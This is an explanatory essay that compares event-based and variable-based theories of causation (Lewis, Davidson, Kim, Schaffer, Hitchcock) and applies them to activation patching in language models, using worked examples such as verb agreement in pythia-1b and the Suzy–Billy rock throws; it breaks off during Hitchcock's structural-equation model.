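# Events and Variables as Targets of Causal Intervention: From Counterfactual Theories to Activation Patching

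## Events, variables and a patched forward pass

Activation patching is an experiment in which a researcher runs a neural network on an input, replaces a number or vector that one part of the network has produced, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how the output changes. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers use it to support causal claims, for instance that a certain component makes a language model write "is" rather than "are" after a singular noun. Philosophers disagree about what kinds of things causal claims relate. Some think a cause is a particular event, such as the throw of a rock, while others think it is a variable having one value rather than another, such as a thermostat being set to 25 degrees rather than 18.

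That disagreement matters when a researcher overwrites an activation, the number or vector that part of a network produces during one computation. The researcher could be testing an event on one run, in which this component produced this vector and the output followed. The test could also concern a variable, a quantity that might have taken many values, two of which the experiment compares. In the numerical example below, the same measurement can count as a clear effect under one description and as no effect under the other.

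### Four kinds of causal claim

An event is a particular happening at a place and time, such as a drought in one region in one year, or one unit's activity on one run of a network. What makes two events the same or different is disputed. A variable is a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, called its values, exactly one of which is actual. In ordinary English, indirect questions pick out variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the examples "what the scale reads", which has a great many values, and "whether I catch the bus", which has two.

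Events and variables can each be tokens or types. A token is a particular case, and a type is a kind of case that can recur. Barack Obama's weight and his neighbour's weight are two token variables of the same type, because their possible values are of the same kind. Combining the event/variable distinction with the token/type distinction gives four kinds of causal claim.

"The drought caused the famine" relates one drought to one famine, and the encyclopedia's name for this relation is token causation. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" concerns no drive in particular and is a claim of type causation. When variables take the place of events, the relation is influence: changing one variable can change the other. "How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows" is a claim of token influence, about one plant. The claim that the amount of novocaine a patient receives affects how much dental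 surgery hurts is one of type influence, since it covers patients in general. (David Lewis, the best-known defender of a counterfactual theory of causation, used "influence" in a narrower sense, for a relation between events.)

The drought claim is true only if there was a drought and a famine. The plant claim doesn't specify how much water the plant got, and it can be true of a plant that its owner never watered. A causal claim about a token can also be true when the corresponding claim about a type is false. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Michael Scriven, someone reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not cause carpet stains in general.

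### Structural equations and interventions

Claims about influence have a standard notation. A structural equation shows how a variable's value is fixed by its direct causes, and it runs in one direction only, which is why authors write ":=" in place of "=". Take a model of two equations from the same encyclopedia entry:

Y := X

Z := X + Y

Nothing in the model determines X, so its value has to come from outside. X influences Z both directly and through Y.

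An intervention sets a variable from outside the model and leaves every other structural equation unchanged. To intervene on Y, one replaces the equation that has Y on its left-hand side with one that sets Y to the chosen value.

| Intervention | X | Y | Z | Equations still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | Y := X and Z := X + Y |
| Set Y to 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | Z := X + Y |
| Set X to 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | Y := X and Z := X + Y |
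| Set Z to 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Y := X |

The second row shows why the deletion matters. In ordinary algebra, Y = X and Y = 5 would imply that X is 5 and Z is 10. The intervention breaks the link from X to Y, so X stays at 2 and Z rises only to 7. In the last row, Z changes without any change in its causes.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines both ideas exactly. A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. One variable is a direct cause, or "parent", of another if all the remaining variables can be fixed at values where some change in the first changes the second. Y is a parent of Z because, with X fixed at 2, changing Y from 2 to 5 changes Z from 4 to 7.

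All of this assumes that one can disrupt a single equation and leave the others alone, a property called modularity. Nancy Cartwright has criticised modularity as a general requirement on causal systems, and Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended it. (Woodward also sets stricter conditions on what counts as an intervention.) The worry is real for a plant or an economy, where a manipulation aimed at one variable may easily disturb several.

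### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and computes a score for every possible next token. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a patching tool for people without technical training.

The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and a block of simple units called a multilayer perceptron that runs after or alongside them. An attention head computes its output at a token position using information from only that position and earlier ones. This lets the model make a verb agree with a subject several words back. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024)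 describes a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, to which heads and perceptrons add their outputs. Addition leaves the stream's earlier contents in place, so information can travel both through a component and around it.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as raw scores for each possible next token. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A forward pass, or run, is one complete computation from an input to an output.

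Pythia-1b, a small model that researchers often study, has 16 layers with 8 attention heads each, and its residual stream holds 2,048 numbers at every position.

### The network read as a causal model

A forward pass already has the form of a system of structural equations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small network as

H₁ := f₁(X), H₂ := f₂(H₁), Y := f₃(H₂),

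where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations in two successive layers, and Y is the output. (Asiaee uses a plain equals sign.) Each activation is a variable, and its value on a given run is whatever vector the network computes there. The functions are the layers' own arithmetic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents this as the standard framing in the field, with the network's computation graph serving as the causal graph. There is no chance in the equations: once the input and the intervention are given, every activation and every logit follows. Randomness enters only afterwards, if the software draws the next token at random from the probabilities.

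Nobody can write down all the equations that connect the drought's failed rains to the famine, but anyone who has a trained network has all of its equations, because the weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and the program code determine each function exactly. Geiger and colleagues therefore hold that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a system, and that we can measure and manipulate its small-scale variables with perfect precision, in "stark contrast to weather, brains, or economies". Modularity also holds, at least at this level, because software can overwrite one stored vector without altering the code or the weights that compute the others.

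Researchers run experiments because a list of a billion weights explains very little to a human reader. They want a shorter account, such as which component carries the information that a sentence's subject is singular, and they cannot read that off the arithmetic. Treating the computation as a causal model also leaves them to choose its variables, which can be single units, whole heads or entire layers, and any claim about a cause depends on that choice.

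The two-equation model above is a simplified version of one step in the residual stream. Let X be the stream before the step, Y a component's output computed from X, and Z the stream after Y is added to X. Overwriting Y changes the component's contribution to Z but not X's direct contribution.

### Three runs

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains activation patching with the inputs "The manager" and "The managers". A competent model should score "is" above "are" after the first and the reverse after the second. The researcher picks a site, meaning a place in the network specified by component, layer and token position, and then carries out three runs:

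1. The original input, "The manager". The researcher records the logits for "is" and "are".
2. The alternative input, "The managers". The researcher saves the activation at the site.
3. The original input again, with one activation replaced. When the computation reaches the site, the software discards the vector the model has just produced there and inserts the saved one. The model computes everything downstream from the inserted vector.

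The order of the first two does not matter. The readout, the output quantity that the researcher compares across runs, is here the logit difference: the score for "is" minus the score for "are". (Mueller subtracts in the opposite order, which only reverses the signs.) With illustrative numbers, the result for a single attention head might look like this:

| Run | "is" | "are" | Logit difference |
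|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "The manager" | 7.0 | 4.0 | +3.0 |
| Alternative: "The managers" | 4.5 | 6.5 | −2.0 |
| Original with one activation replaced | 5.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |

Changing the whole input moves the logit difference by 5.0, while changing only the head's output moves it by 2.5. The third run is a hard intervention in the sense defined above because it replaces the head's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Here the constant is the vector that the head computes on another input, though researchers also insert other values.

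The choice of a single head as the site matters in this example. The two inputs differ only in their final token (assuming the model treats "managers" as one token), so replacing the entire residual stream at that position, at any layer, would reproduce the alternative run's output exactly. That result would be certain in advance and would not show which component is responsible for the difference in output.

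Terminology varies from paper to paper. Lincroft and colleagues use the terms "source prompt" and "target prompt". In their example, the target prompt was a sentence about the Colosseum, and the model predicted "Rome". They replaced one of its layer-20 activations with the one at "Tower" in the source prompt, a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the prediction changed to "Paris".

A published experiment on grammatical number shows what real measurements look like. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied pythia-1b on sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors", with "manager" among their sixteen subject nouns. Their readout was the log probability of the verb form that fits the original sentence minus that of the form that fits the alternative. This equals a logit difference, because softmax divides both exponentiated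 scores by the same total and the total cancels:

log(p_is / p_are) = logit_is − logit_are.

Over 192 pairs of sentences the average gap was +3.48 on the original inputs, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the fitting verb, and −3.48 on the alternatives. The researchers then replaced the output of one attention head, number 7 in layer 13, with its output on the alternative input. The average gap fell to −1.25, so that the verb form for the other sentence now led by about 3.5 to 1. They express the result as a share of the full distance between the two inputs:

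(3.48 − (−1.25)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 4.73 / 6.96 ≈ 68%.

The same formula gives 50% for both the manager table and Y in the two-equation model, where setting Y to 5 moved Z by 3 and setting X to 5 moved Z by 6. In pythia-1b, some of the remaining 32% evidently reaches the output by other routes. Yao and colleagues found a weaker second channel through a head in layer 15.

### Which claim the patch supports

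With the layer-13 head as the candidate cause, each of the four kinds of claim has a counterpart inside the network.

| Kind of claim | Everyday example | Example in pythia-1b |
|---|---|---|
| Token causation | The drought caused the famine. | On this run, the head's producing the vector it did caused "is" to outscore "are". |
| Type causation | Drowsy driving causes crashes. | The vectors this head produces for singular subjects cause "is" to outscore "are". |
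| Token influence | How much I water my plant influences its height. | On this run, which vector the head produces influences the gap between "is" and "are". |
| Type influence | How much novocaine patients receive affects their pain. | In sentences of this form, which vector the head produces influences the gap between "is" and "are". |

A single patched run can establish token influence, which requires only that two values of the head's output give different gaps while the input and every other equation stay the same, as they did here. A patch that changed nothing would be weaker evidence that the head had no influence, because some third value might have changed the gap, or another component might carry the same information. Lincroft and colleagues take an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was "encoded elsewhere", which is one explanation among several. *What Can Activation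 Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for idealised two-site cases that patching one site at a time can miss an interaction between them.

The claim of token causation is harder to settle. In the illustrative manager example, "is" outscored "are" by 3.0 before the patch and by 0.5 after it. The size of the gap therefore depended on the head, but "is" came out ahead both times, so that event did not. A researcher who treats the effect as a variable will report that the head accounts for half the distance between the inputs, while one who treats it as an event will report that it would have occurred anyway.

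The cause raises a similar difficulty. Asking whether the output depended on an event means asking what would have happened without it, but the head produces a vector on every run. Even a vector of zeros is a value that the later layers will compute with. The researcher always has to replace the actual vector with another one, so the experiment compares two values of a variable even when the conclusion is about an event.

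The type claims require many runs. The average that Yao and colleagues report is good evidence of type influence in sentences built on their template. It does not show that the patch reversed the verb in every pair, because the original verb could have stayed ahead in some pairs even with an average of −1.25. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They hold that interventions support claims about how an edit changes a measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. They treat claims about what one particular forward pass would have produced as more demanding, and largely unverifiable when nobody has observed the intervention in question. For a deterministic network whose weights are available, much of that difficulty disappears once the researcher has specified the prompt, the site and the replacement vector,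 because the researcher can then carry out the counterfactual run.

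## Describing the cause as an event

The claim that a head's vector on one run caused "is" to outscore "are" relates two particular events. David Lewis analysed such claims early in his career and heavily revised his analysis late in his career. Both versions explain causation through counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Both also raise the question of how much an event could have differed while remaining the same event.

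### Dependence and chains of dependence

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) starts from events in the everyday sense, such as battles, kisses and falls. When two events c and e both occurred, e causally depends on c if e would not have occurred had c not occurred. Lewis evaluates that conditional by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that history might have gone. It is true if some world with neither event is more like the actual world than any world with e but not c. He wants to define what it is to be one of an event's causes, however unremarkable, and sets aside why people single out one of them as "the" cause.

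The two events must be distinct, which for Lewis means that they have no part in common. Someone who writes "Larry" could not have done so without writing "rr", but writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry" and so is not a cause of it. Likewise, a layer's output vector in a neural network would have been different if its fifth number had been different, but that number is part of the vector and so cannot cause it.

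The counterfactuals must also not "backtrack" from a change in an effect to a change in its causes. A working barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, but Lewis holds that if the reading had been higher, the pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong, because a faulty instrument is a smaller departure from actuality than different weather. To work out what would have happened without an event, we keep history as it was until just before the event, allow a small violation of the laws of nature to prevent it, and then let the laws apply again. By the same rule, a falling barometer does not count as a cause of the storm that follows.

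In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul reach the same result more directly. They take the complete state of the world at the time of c, change it only in the region where c happens and only enough that c does not occur, and then run the actual laws forward to see whether e occurs. Activation patching follows nearly the same steps, with the network's weights in place of the laws of nature. The patch lowers the activation without changing the sentence, whereas someone who backtracked would conclude that the sentence must have been different.

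Lewis thinks dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example in which two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. B sees A pull the trigger and doesn't fire, and A's bullet kills the dictator. If A had not taken aim, B would have fired and killed the dictator, so the death does not depend on A's taking aim. Yet A's taking aim plainly helped to cause it. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause brings about the effect and stops a backup that would otherwise have done so.

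Lewis's solution is to say that one event causes another if a chain of events leads from the first to the second and each depends on the one before. The bullet in mid-flight depends on A's having taken aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by that time B has given up the shot. No such chain leads from B to the death. The second link holds only with the ban on backtracking. Without it, one could argue that if there had been no bullet in the air, A would never have aimed, and so B would have fired.

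### Telling events apart

To use this theory, one has to know which events there are. Donald Davidson's test case is a metal ball that spins on a hotplate while it heats up. The spinning and the heating occupy the same place and time, but they seem to have different causes and effects. The hotplate causes the heating but not the spinning, and the heating warms the surroundings while the spinning apparently does not.

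E. J. Lemmon and W. V. Quine identify an event with a region of spacetime. On their view, the ball's spinning and its heating are one event, so whatever caused the heating also caused the spinning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one defence of this odd result, which is that causal claims contain unspoken contrasts. On this defence, the hotplate caused the event to happen rather than the ball staying cool, but did not cause it to happen rather than the ball staying still.

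Davidson proposed that events are the same if and only if they have the same causes and the same effects. If the hotplate caused the heating and not the spinning, the heating and the spinning are two events. But an experimenter has to know the causal facts before using this criterion to decide whether there is one event or two, which is awkward when the aim is to discover those facts. Davidson later gave up the criterion in favour of Quine's view, according to the reference article *Event Theory*.

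For Jaegwon Kim, an event is an object's having a property at a time. The ball's heating and its spinning over the same interval are two events because they involve different properties. The number of events therefore depends on which properties one admits. Kim distinguishes Caesar's death from his violent death because dying and dying violently are different properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) points out that the theory does not require this distinction, since "dying" and "dying violently" could refer to a single property that the longer phrase describes more fully.

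Lewis (1986), in *Events*, identifies an event with a property of spacetime regions. By a property he means a class, so an event is the class of all the regions where it occurs, in this world and in merely possible ones, with at most one region per world. A ball that heats while spinning could have heated without spinning, so some regions belong to the heating but not to the spinning. The heating and the spinning are therefore two events.

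A class of this kind includes every way the event could have occurred. In Lewis's example, John is tense and says "Hello" too loudly, and Fred returns the greeting. Lewis distinguishes a saying of "Hello" that happened to be loud from a loud saying of "Hello" that could not have been soft. Fred replied because of the first event, not the second, since he would also have replied to a quiet "Hello". John's tension was a cause of the second event but not of the first. Neither event caused the other, because they are not distinct in Lewis's sense.

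An event is fragile if a slight difference in its time or manner would have made it a different event. Lewis complains that events become far too fragile if an object, a property and an exact time are all essential to them. Suppose a patient would have died at 4:08, but a doctor keeps him alive until 4:12. If the time is essential, the death at 4:12 would not have occurred without the doctor, so the doctor caused it. Lewis also avoids the opposite extreme, where a person's death would be the same event however and whenever it came. In that case, the only way to cause the death would be to make the person mortal when they would otherwise have lived forever.

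### What it means for an event not to occur

Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, imagines waving his right hand at an auction. Someone remarks that if that wave had not occurred, the auctioneer would not have thought he was bidding. If he had raised his hand an inch higher, the auctioneer would still have thought so, so the remark can be true only if the slightly higher wave counts as the same wave. Bennett leaves open whether waving his left hand instead would also count as the same wave, since his point is that the truth of the remark depends on the answer.

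The difficulty gets worse for fragile events. The smallest departure from history in which c does not occur is one in which something almost exactly like c occurs instead. The replacement's effects will usually be almost exactly like those of c, so hardly anything will depend on c. Collins and colleagues' recipe has the same consequence for fragile events, because it uses the smallest sufficient change.

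In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) denies that people reason this way. When they suppose that an event did not occur, they imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", with no approximation of it left behind. If Bennett's wave is excised, the hand is at rest. Lewis had earlier considered writing this requirement into the definition of dependence, but by 2000 he preferred a remedy that would also handle a kind of preemption his first theory could not.

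### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. But the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, because without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle.

A chain of dependences rescued the theory in the case of the assassins, and here there is none to be found. Suzy's rock in mid-flight depends on her throw. The shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock in mid-flight, because Billy's rock is also in the air and nothing has yet stopped it. The only thing that prevents Billy's rock from hitting the bottle is the shattering itself. Philosophers call this late preemption. (Many of them now approach the story with structural equations, which describe the throws as values of variables.)

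Lewis objects to treating the shattering as fragile. On that view, the shattering that would have happened without Suzy, a moment later and from a different rock, is a different event, so the actual shattering depends on her throw. He argues that people normally allow that an event might have happened slightly later or in a slightly different way, so it would be inconsistent to deny this only when a theory of causation would otherwise fail.

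His other objection is that fragile effects have too many causes. Suppose that someone eats dinner and then takes poison, which enters the bloodstream more slowly on a full stomach. The death comes later than it would have without the dinner, so if the death is fragile, the dinner is one of its causes. Similarly, if the shattering is fragile, a distant planet is one of its causes, because the planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock. The gravity of Billy's rock also alters that path, so Billy's throw is a cause too, and the solution fails.

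### Influence through alterations

In his 2000 theory, Lewis no longer asks where one event ends and another begins. An alteration of an event is a fully specific way that the event, or a similar one, could happen. Goh (2020) gives the example of a vase shattering a millisecond later and into more pieces than it actually did. Lewis takes no position on whether that would have been the same shattering. He applies the concept of alterations to causes as well as effects.

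Consider an event c and a substantial range of its alterations, c₁, c₂ and so on, which includes the actual one and none too distant from it. Each would have been followed by a corresponding alteration of an event e, labelled e₁, e₂ and so on. If at least some of these alterations of e differ from one another, c influences e. Whether, when and how e happens then depends on whether, when and how c happens. Causation is defined as a chain of influence, where it was formerly defined as a chain of dependence.

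If Billy's throw stays as it was but Suzy throws a heavier rock, throws sooner, or aims at the neck of the bottle, the shattering changes each time. Varying Billy's throw in the same ways, with Suzy's as it was, changes the shattering only very slightly, through the gravity of Billy's rock. Lewis accepts that influence comes in degrees, and says that people ignore such tiny amounts just as they call a box empty when it has a little dust in it.

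The theory also handles a case in which the effect would still occur if the cause were removed. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance. They would still have advanced if either officer had kept silent. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, but the same change in the sergeant's order would have made no difference. An experimenter who only silenced one officer at a time would find no difference between them.

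Lewis keeps the chains of influence because a sufficiently thorough backup can block direct influence. In an example he adapts from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist stands ready to take over Jones's brain if Jones is about to do anything she does not want. Jones behaves as she wishes, so she does nothing. No change to his initial brain state would have changed his behaviour, but Lewis finds influence at each of two steps between them. Philosophers still dispute whether such stepwise influence is enough for causation. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that a counterexample by Ned Hall is more damaging than one by Jonathan Schaffer because Hall's lacks the stepwise pattern Lewis relies on.

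### The earlier throw and the December rain

Some alterations of Billy's throw would also alter the shattering. Suppose that Suzy's rock hits the bottle at 2.0 seconds and that Billy's would have reached it at 2.3. If Billy throws 0.1 seconds sooner, the shattering is unchanged, but if he throws 0.5 seconds sooner, his rock breaks the bottle at 1.8 seconds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Lewis has to call alterations like the second too distant to count. He has no measure of distance that would justify this, and he himself uses throwing sooner to establish Suzy's influence. He can still say that Suzy's throw has much more influence than Billy's, since the shattering responds to even small changes in Suzy's throw. But people make a stronger claim, that Billy's throw was not a cause at all.

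The other objection concerns delays. Suppose heavy rain falls in December and a forest burns in February, but without the rain it would have burned in January. The rain affected when the fire happened, and probably how, so on Lewis's theory it was a cause of the fire. Bennett, who first raised the problem (with April rain and a fire in June), thinks no theory should persuade anyone that the rain was a cause. He observes that people readily call an event a cause if it makes something happen sooner, but seldom if it makes it happen later.

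Lewis accepts the conclusion. He thinks the rain prevented one version of the fire and caused another, and that people who feel they have to choose will say "prevented". He also notes that Bennett later abandoned the asymmetry between hastening and delaying. But the objection does not rest on that asymmetry alone, because the dinner influenced the poisoned diner's death in much the same way, and few people would call the dinner a cause.

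Common sense allows that the dinner made the death slow and that the rain delayed the fire. So people seem to agree with Lewis about what the rain affected, but they object when he describes that as causing the fire. "The rain influenced when the forest burned" sounds acceptable, and it is a claim about a variable.

### An activation of 3.7

Suppose, as an invented example, that one unit in a language model has an activation of 3.7 on a particular run, and that if nothing else on the run changes, the logit difference between "is" and "are" equals 2a − 5, where a is the unit's activation. None of the theories above was about artificial neural networks, so any conclusion about the unit comes from applying them here, not from a published result.

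| Activation | Logit difference | Verb ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 (actual) | +2.4 | "is" |
| 3.6 | +2.2 | "is" |
| 2.4 | −0.2 | "are" |
| 0 | −5.0 | "are" |

The theories differ on whether the event would have been the same if the unit's activation had been 3.6, so they also differ on what a patch does to the event.

| Theory | Is 3.6 the same event as 3.7? | Effect of inserting 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
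| Quine and Lemmon | Yes, if the region is all that matters | Alters the event |
| Davidson's earlier view | No, because the causes and effects differ | Removes it and puts another in its place |
| Kim | No if the property is "being at 3.7", yes if it is "being above 2.5" | Depends on the property |
| Lewis (1986) | Two events occurred, and only one of them could have had a value of 3.6 | Removes one and alters the other |
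| Lewis (2000) | No answer needed | Produces an alteration |

Quine and Davidson meant their criteria for actual events, but the first two rows also apply them to merely possible ones. If an event is just a region of spacetime, as on Quine's criterion, no value that a researcher could insert would remove the event, because the same hardware would still hold a value at the same moment, such as 3.6 instead of 3.7. On Davidson's criterion, any insertion would replace the event, because the inserted activation comes from the researcher's software, whereas the original came from the earlier layers. This holds even if the researcher writes 3.7 back over 3.7, which changes nothing downstream.

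In practice, the patched run happens after the original run, so its activation is a separate event on any of these views. The patched run still shows what would have happened in the original run with the same patch, because the network is deterministic.

The verdict of Lewis's *Events* resembles the one about John's greeting. One event is the unit's being at exactly 3.7. Another is its being above 2.5, which happened to take the form of 3.7. (Lewis doesn't accept every class of regions as an event. He rejects miscellaneous combinations such as "talking or walking", but "above 2.5" seems unified enough to pass.)

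Whether the narrow event caused "is" to come out ahead depends on what counts as the event's absence. If its absence means the nearest alternative, the activation would have been 3.6, or a value even closer to 3.7, and "is" would still have been ahead, so its lead did not depend on the event. If the event has to be cleanly excised, the answer may well be different, but a unit has no state equivalent to a hand at rest, since even zero is a value. If the activation is set to zero, a common but debatable choice, "are" leads by 5.0, so the lead of "is" did depend on the event.

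The two readings agree when the event is described broadly, as the unit being above 2.5. Any activation of 2.5 or less leaves "is" level or behind, so "is" came out ahead because the unit was above 2.5, much as Fred replied because John said "Hello". But a researcher wouldn't know the threshold in advance and would have to try several values to find it. A researcher who inserted only 3.6 would get the misleading impression that the unit didn't affect which verb won.

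On Lewis's 2000 theory, we can leave all of this undecided. Activations of 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 would have given logit differences of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6, which is a pattern of influence even though "is" stays ahead throughout. Likewise, the illustrative patch that cut the lead of "is" from 3.0 to 0.5 in the sentence about the manager is evidence of influence in Lewis's sense. This evidence is limited because one patch supplies only one alteration besides the actual one, and Lewis requires a substantial range.

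Billy's earlier throw also has a counterpart here. Suppose a second unit, with activation b, adds max(0, b − 4) to the logit difference. On this run b is 1.9. Setting it to 1.8 or 2.5 has no effect, while setting it to 6.0 adds 2.0. Whether the second unit's activation influenced the output depends on whether 6.0 is too distant from 1.9, and Lewis's theory does not specify how to decide. A researcher could check whether the unit ever reaches 6.0 on ordinary text, but that standard would depend on other runs and not on the event itself.

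A set of alterations of the unit's activation looks much like a variable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock has suggested that the values of variables are alterations in Lewis's sense. On that proposal, activations of 3.6 and 3.7 are two values of one variable, whether or not they would have been the same event.

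## Describing the cause as the value of a variable

Describing a cause as a variable having a certain value doesn't require a new account of events. Kim's events, for example, can serve as the values. A variable also groups the event that happened with alternatives that exclude it and one another. The same event can belong to several groups, and whether it counts as a cause may depend on which group the speaker has in mind.

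### One theft, three variables

Suppose Susan steals a bike from a shop with perfect security, so the police will arrest her if she steals anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three variables that all have this theft as their actual value.

| Variable | Actual value | Alternative | Would the police still arrest Susan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steals the bike | Susan steals the bike | Alex steals the bike | No, if she steals nothing else |
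| What Susan steals | Susan steals the bike | Susan steals the canoe | Yes |
| What Susan does to the bike | Susan steals the bike | Susan buys the bike | No |

Susan's arrest depended on what she did to the bike but not on which item she stole, since she would also have been arrested for stealing the canoe.

English speakers mark this difference by stress, as Fred Dretske noticed in 1977. "Susan's *stealing* the bike caused her to be arrested" sounds true, while "Susan's stealing the *bike* caused her to be arrested" sounds false. Dretske concluded that causes must be more finely divided than events, and called these finer causes event allomorphs. A defender of variables can say that stress shows which variable the speaker means. But then, if the two sentences differ in truth, "what Susan steals" having its actual value is one cause and "what Susan does to the bike" having its actual value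 is another, even though neither could hold without the other.

Some philosophers take that consequence as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. Michael Strevens treats such sentences as claims about what explains what, so one can be true and another false without there being two causes. Others compare "causes" to quotation marks. "Caesar's crossing the Rubicon" and "the start of the Roman Civil War" describe the same event, but only the first phrase has four words. Perhaps "causes" is likewise sensitive to how a speaker describes an event.

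Lewis's theory of events suggests another answer. A shoplifter steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Lewis can distinguish her theft of a cake from her acquisition of a coconut cake, two events that happened together. If she would otherwise have bought the same cake, the illness depended on the acquisition and not on the theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a weakness in this answer. If she couldn't afford the coconut cake and would otherwise have bought a plain bun, she would have stayed well without stealing. The illness then did depend on the theft, yet it still sounds wrong to say that *stealing* the cake made her ill. Describing the cause as the value of a variable avoids this problem because the speaker chooses which alternatives the variable includes. Here the alternative is that she buys the same cake, so nobody has to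 work out what she would have done.

### Contrasts within the causal relation

Jonathan Schaffer treats the cause as a single event and includes the alternatives to it in the causal relation. Weber and De Bal report his thesis that causation relates four things: the cause, a set of events contrasted with the cause, the effect, and a set of events contrasted with the effect. For example, Susan's stealing the bike rather than buying it caused the police to arrest her rather than leave her alone, but her stealing the bike rather than the canoe did not. Even Quine's very coarse events are sufficient on this account, because the contrasts provide all the distinctions missing from the events.

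Whether a causal claim is true can depend on what the cause and the effect are each contrasted with. Paul's smoking a pack a day rather than not at all may have caused his lung cancer, but his smoking one pack rather than two did not. Adam's hunger caused him to eat an apple rather than toss it aside, but it didn't cause him to eat the apple rather than a pear. Listeners usually work out the intended contrasts from context, but once a speaker has stated all four terms (the cause, the effect and the contrast for each), context no longer affects whether the claim is true.

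Stated in this form, the result of the illustrative patch on "The manager" is not puzzling. The logit difference was 3.0 rather than 0.5 because the head produced its own vector rather than the one from "The managers". That did not cause "is" to come out ahead of "are", because "is" comes out ahead with either vector.

Contrasts also affect how causal claims combine into chains. In an example by Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby, but the salts did not cause the ignition. Cei Maslen attributes this to a mismatch between the contrasts, since the salts made the flame purple rather than yellow, while the ignition happened because there was a flame rather than none.

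The same mistake is easy to make with a network. Suppose patching one head lowers a later unit from 5 to 4, and setting this unit to 0 reverses the verb. It does not follow that patching the head reverses the verb, because patching only lowers the unit to 4, a value nobody has tested. Schaffer holds that chains are reliable when the contrasts match, but to defend this against cases where the first cause also reaches the outcome by another route, he has to assume that his events could not have occurred in any other possible world.

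### A death on Monday or Tuesday

Patricia is terminally ill and would have died on Tuesday, but because of a clerical error the doctors give her too much morphine and she dies on Monday. Christopher Hitchcock asks whether to represent the two possible deaths as the same value of one variable, different values of one variable, or values of different variables.

| Variable | With the overdose | Without it | Does the overdose change the value? |
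|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Patricia dies on Monday or Tuesday | She does | She does | No |
| When Patricia dies | Monday | Tuesday | Yes |
| Whether she has died by Monday night | She has | She has not | Yes |
| Whether she has died by Tuesday night | She has | She has | No |

The last two rows are separate variables because their values don't exclude each other. Someone who has died by Monday night has also died by Tuesday night.

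The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there may be no need to choose among the four variables, since all of them could exist, each with its own relations of influence. In Lewis's early theory, by contrast, the answer depended on whether the death on Tuesday would have been the same event. Anyone using variables can say, without settling that question, that the overdose influenced when Patricia died but not whether she died by Tuesday night.

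This does not settle everything, because nearly everyone would also say that the overdose killed her. Her disease remained a deadly backup until she died, as Billy's rock remained a threat until the bottle shattered. The overdose's influence on when she died is not enough to explain that judgement, as the case of the December rain and the forest fire showed. A theory of token causation has to use more of the model than simple dependence.

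### The rock throws in five equations

Philosophers who used counterfactuals worked mostly on token causation, while statisticians and econometricians who used causal models worked mostly on type causation. Hitchcock (2001) notes that the two lines of work developed largely independently. His own theory applies the modellers' equations to the philosophers' cases. The model of Suzy and Billy has five variables, each 1 for yes or 0 for no: whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT), whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH), whether Billy's does (BH), and whether the bottle shatters (BS).

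ST := 1

BT := 1

SH := ST

BH := min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS := max(SH, BH)

The fourth equation means that Billy's rock hits only if he throws it and Suzy's rock has not already hit. The fifth means that one hit is enough to shatter the bottle.

A route is a sequence of variables in which each is a direct cause of the next. To test a route, we take the variables that lie only on other routes between the same two endpoints and hold them at their actual values. We then change the first variable on the route. If the last one changes, the route is active. On Hitchcock's definition, one event is a cause of another if at least one active route connects their variables in an appropriate model.

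| Setting | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
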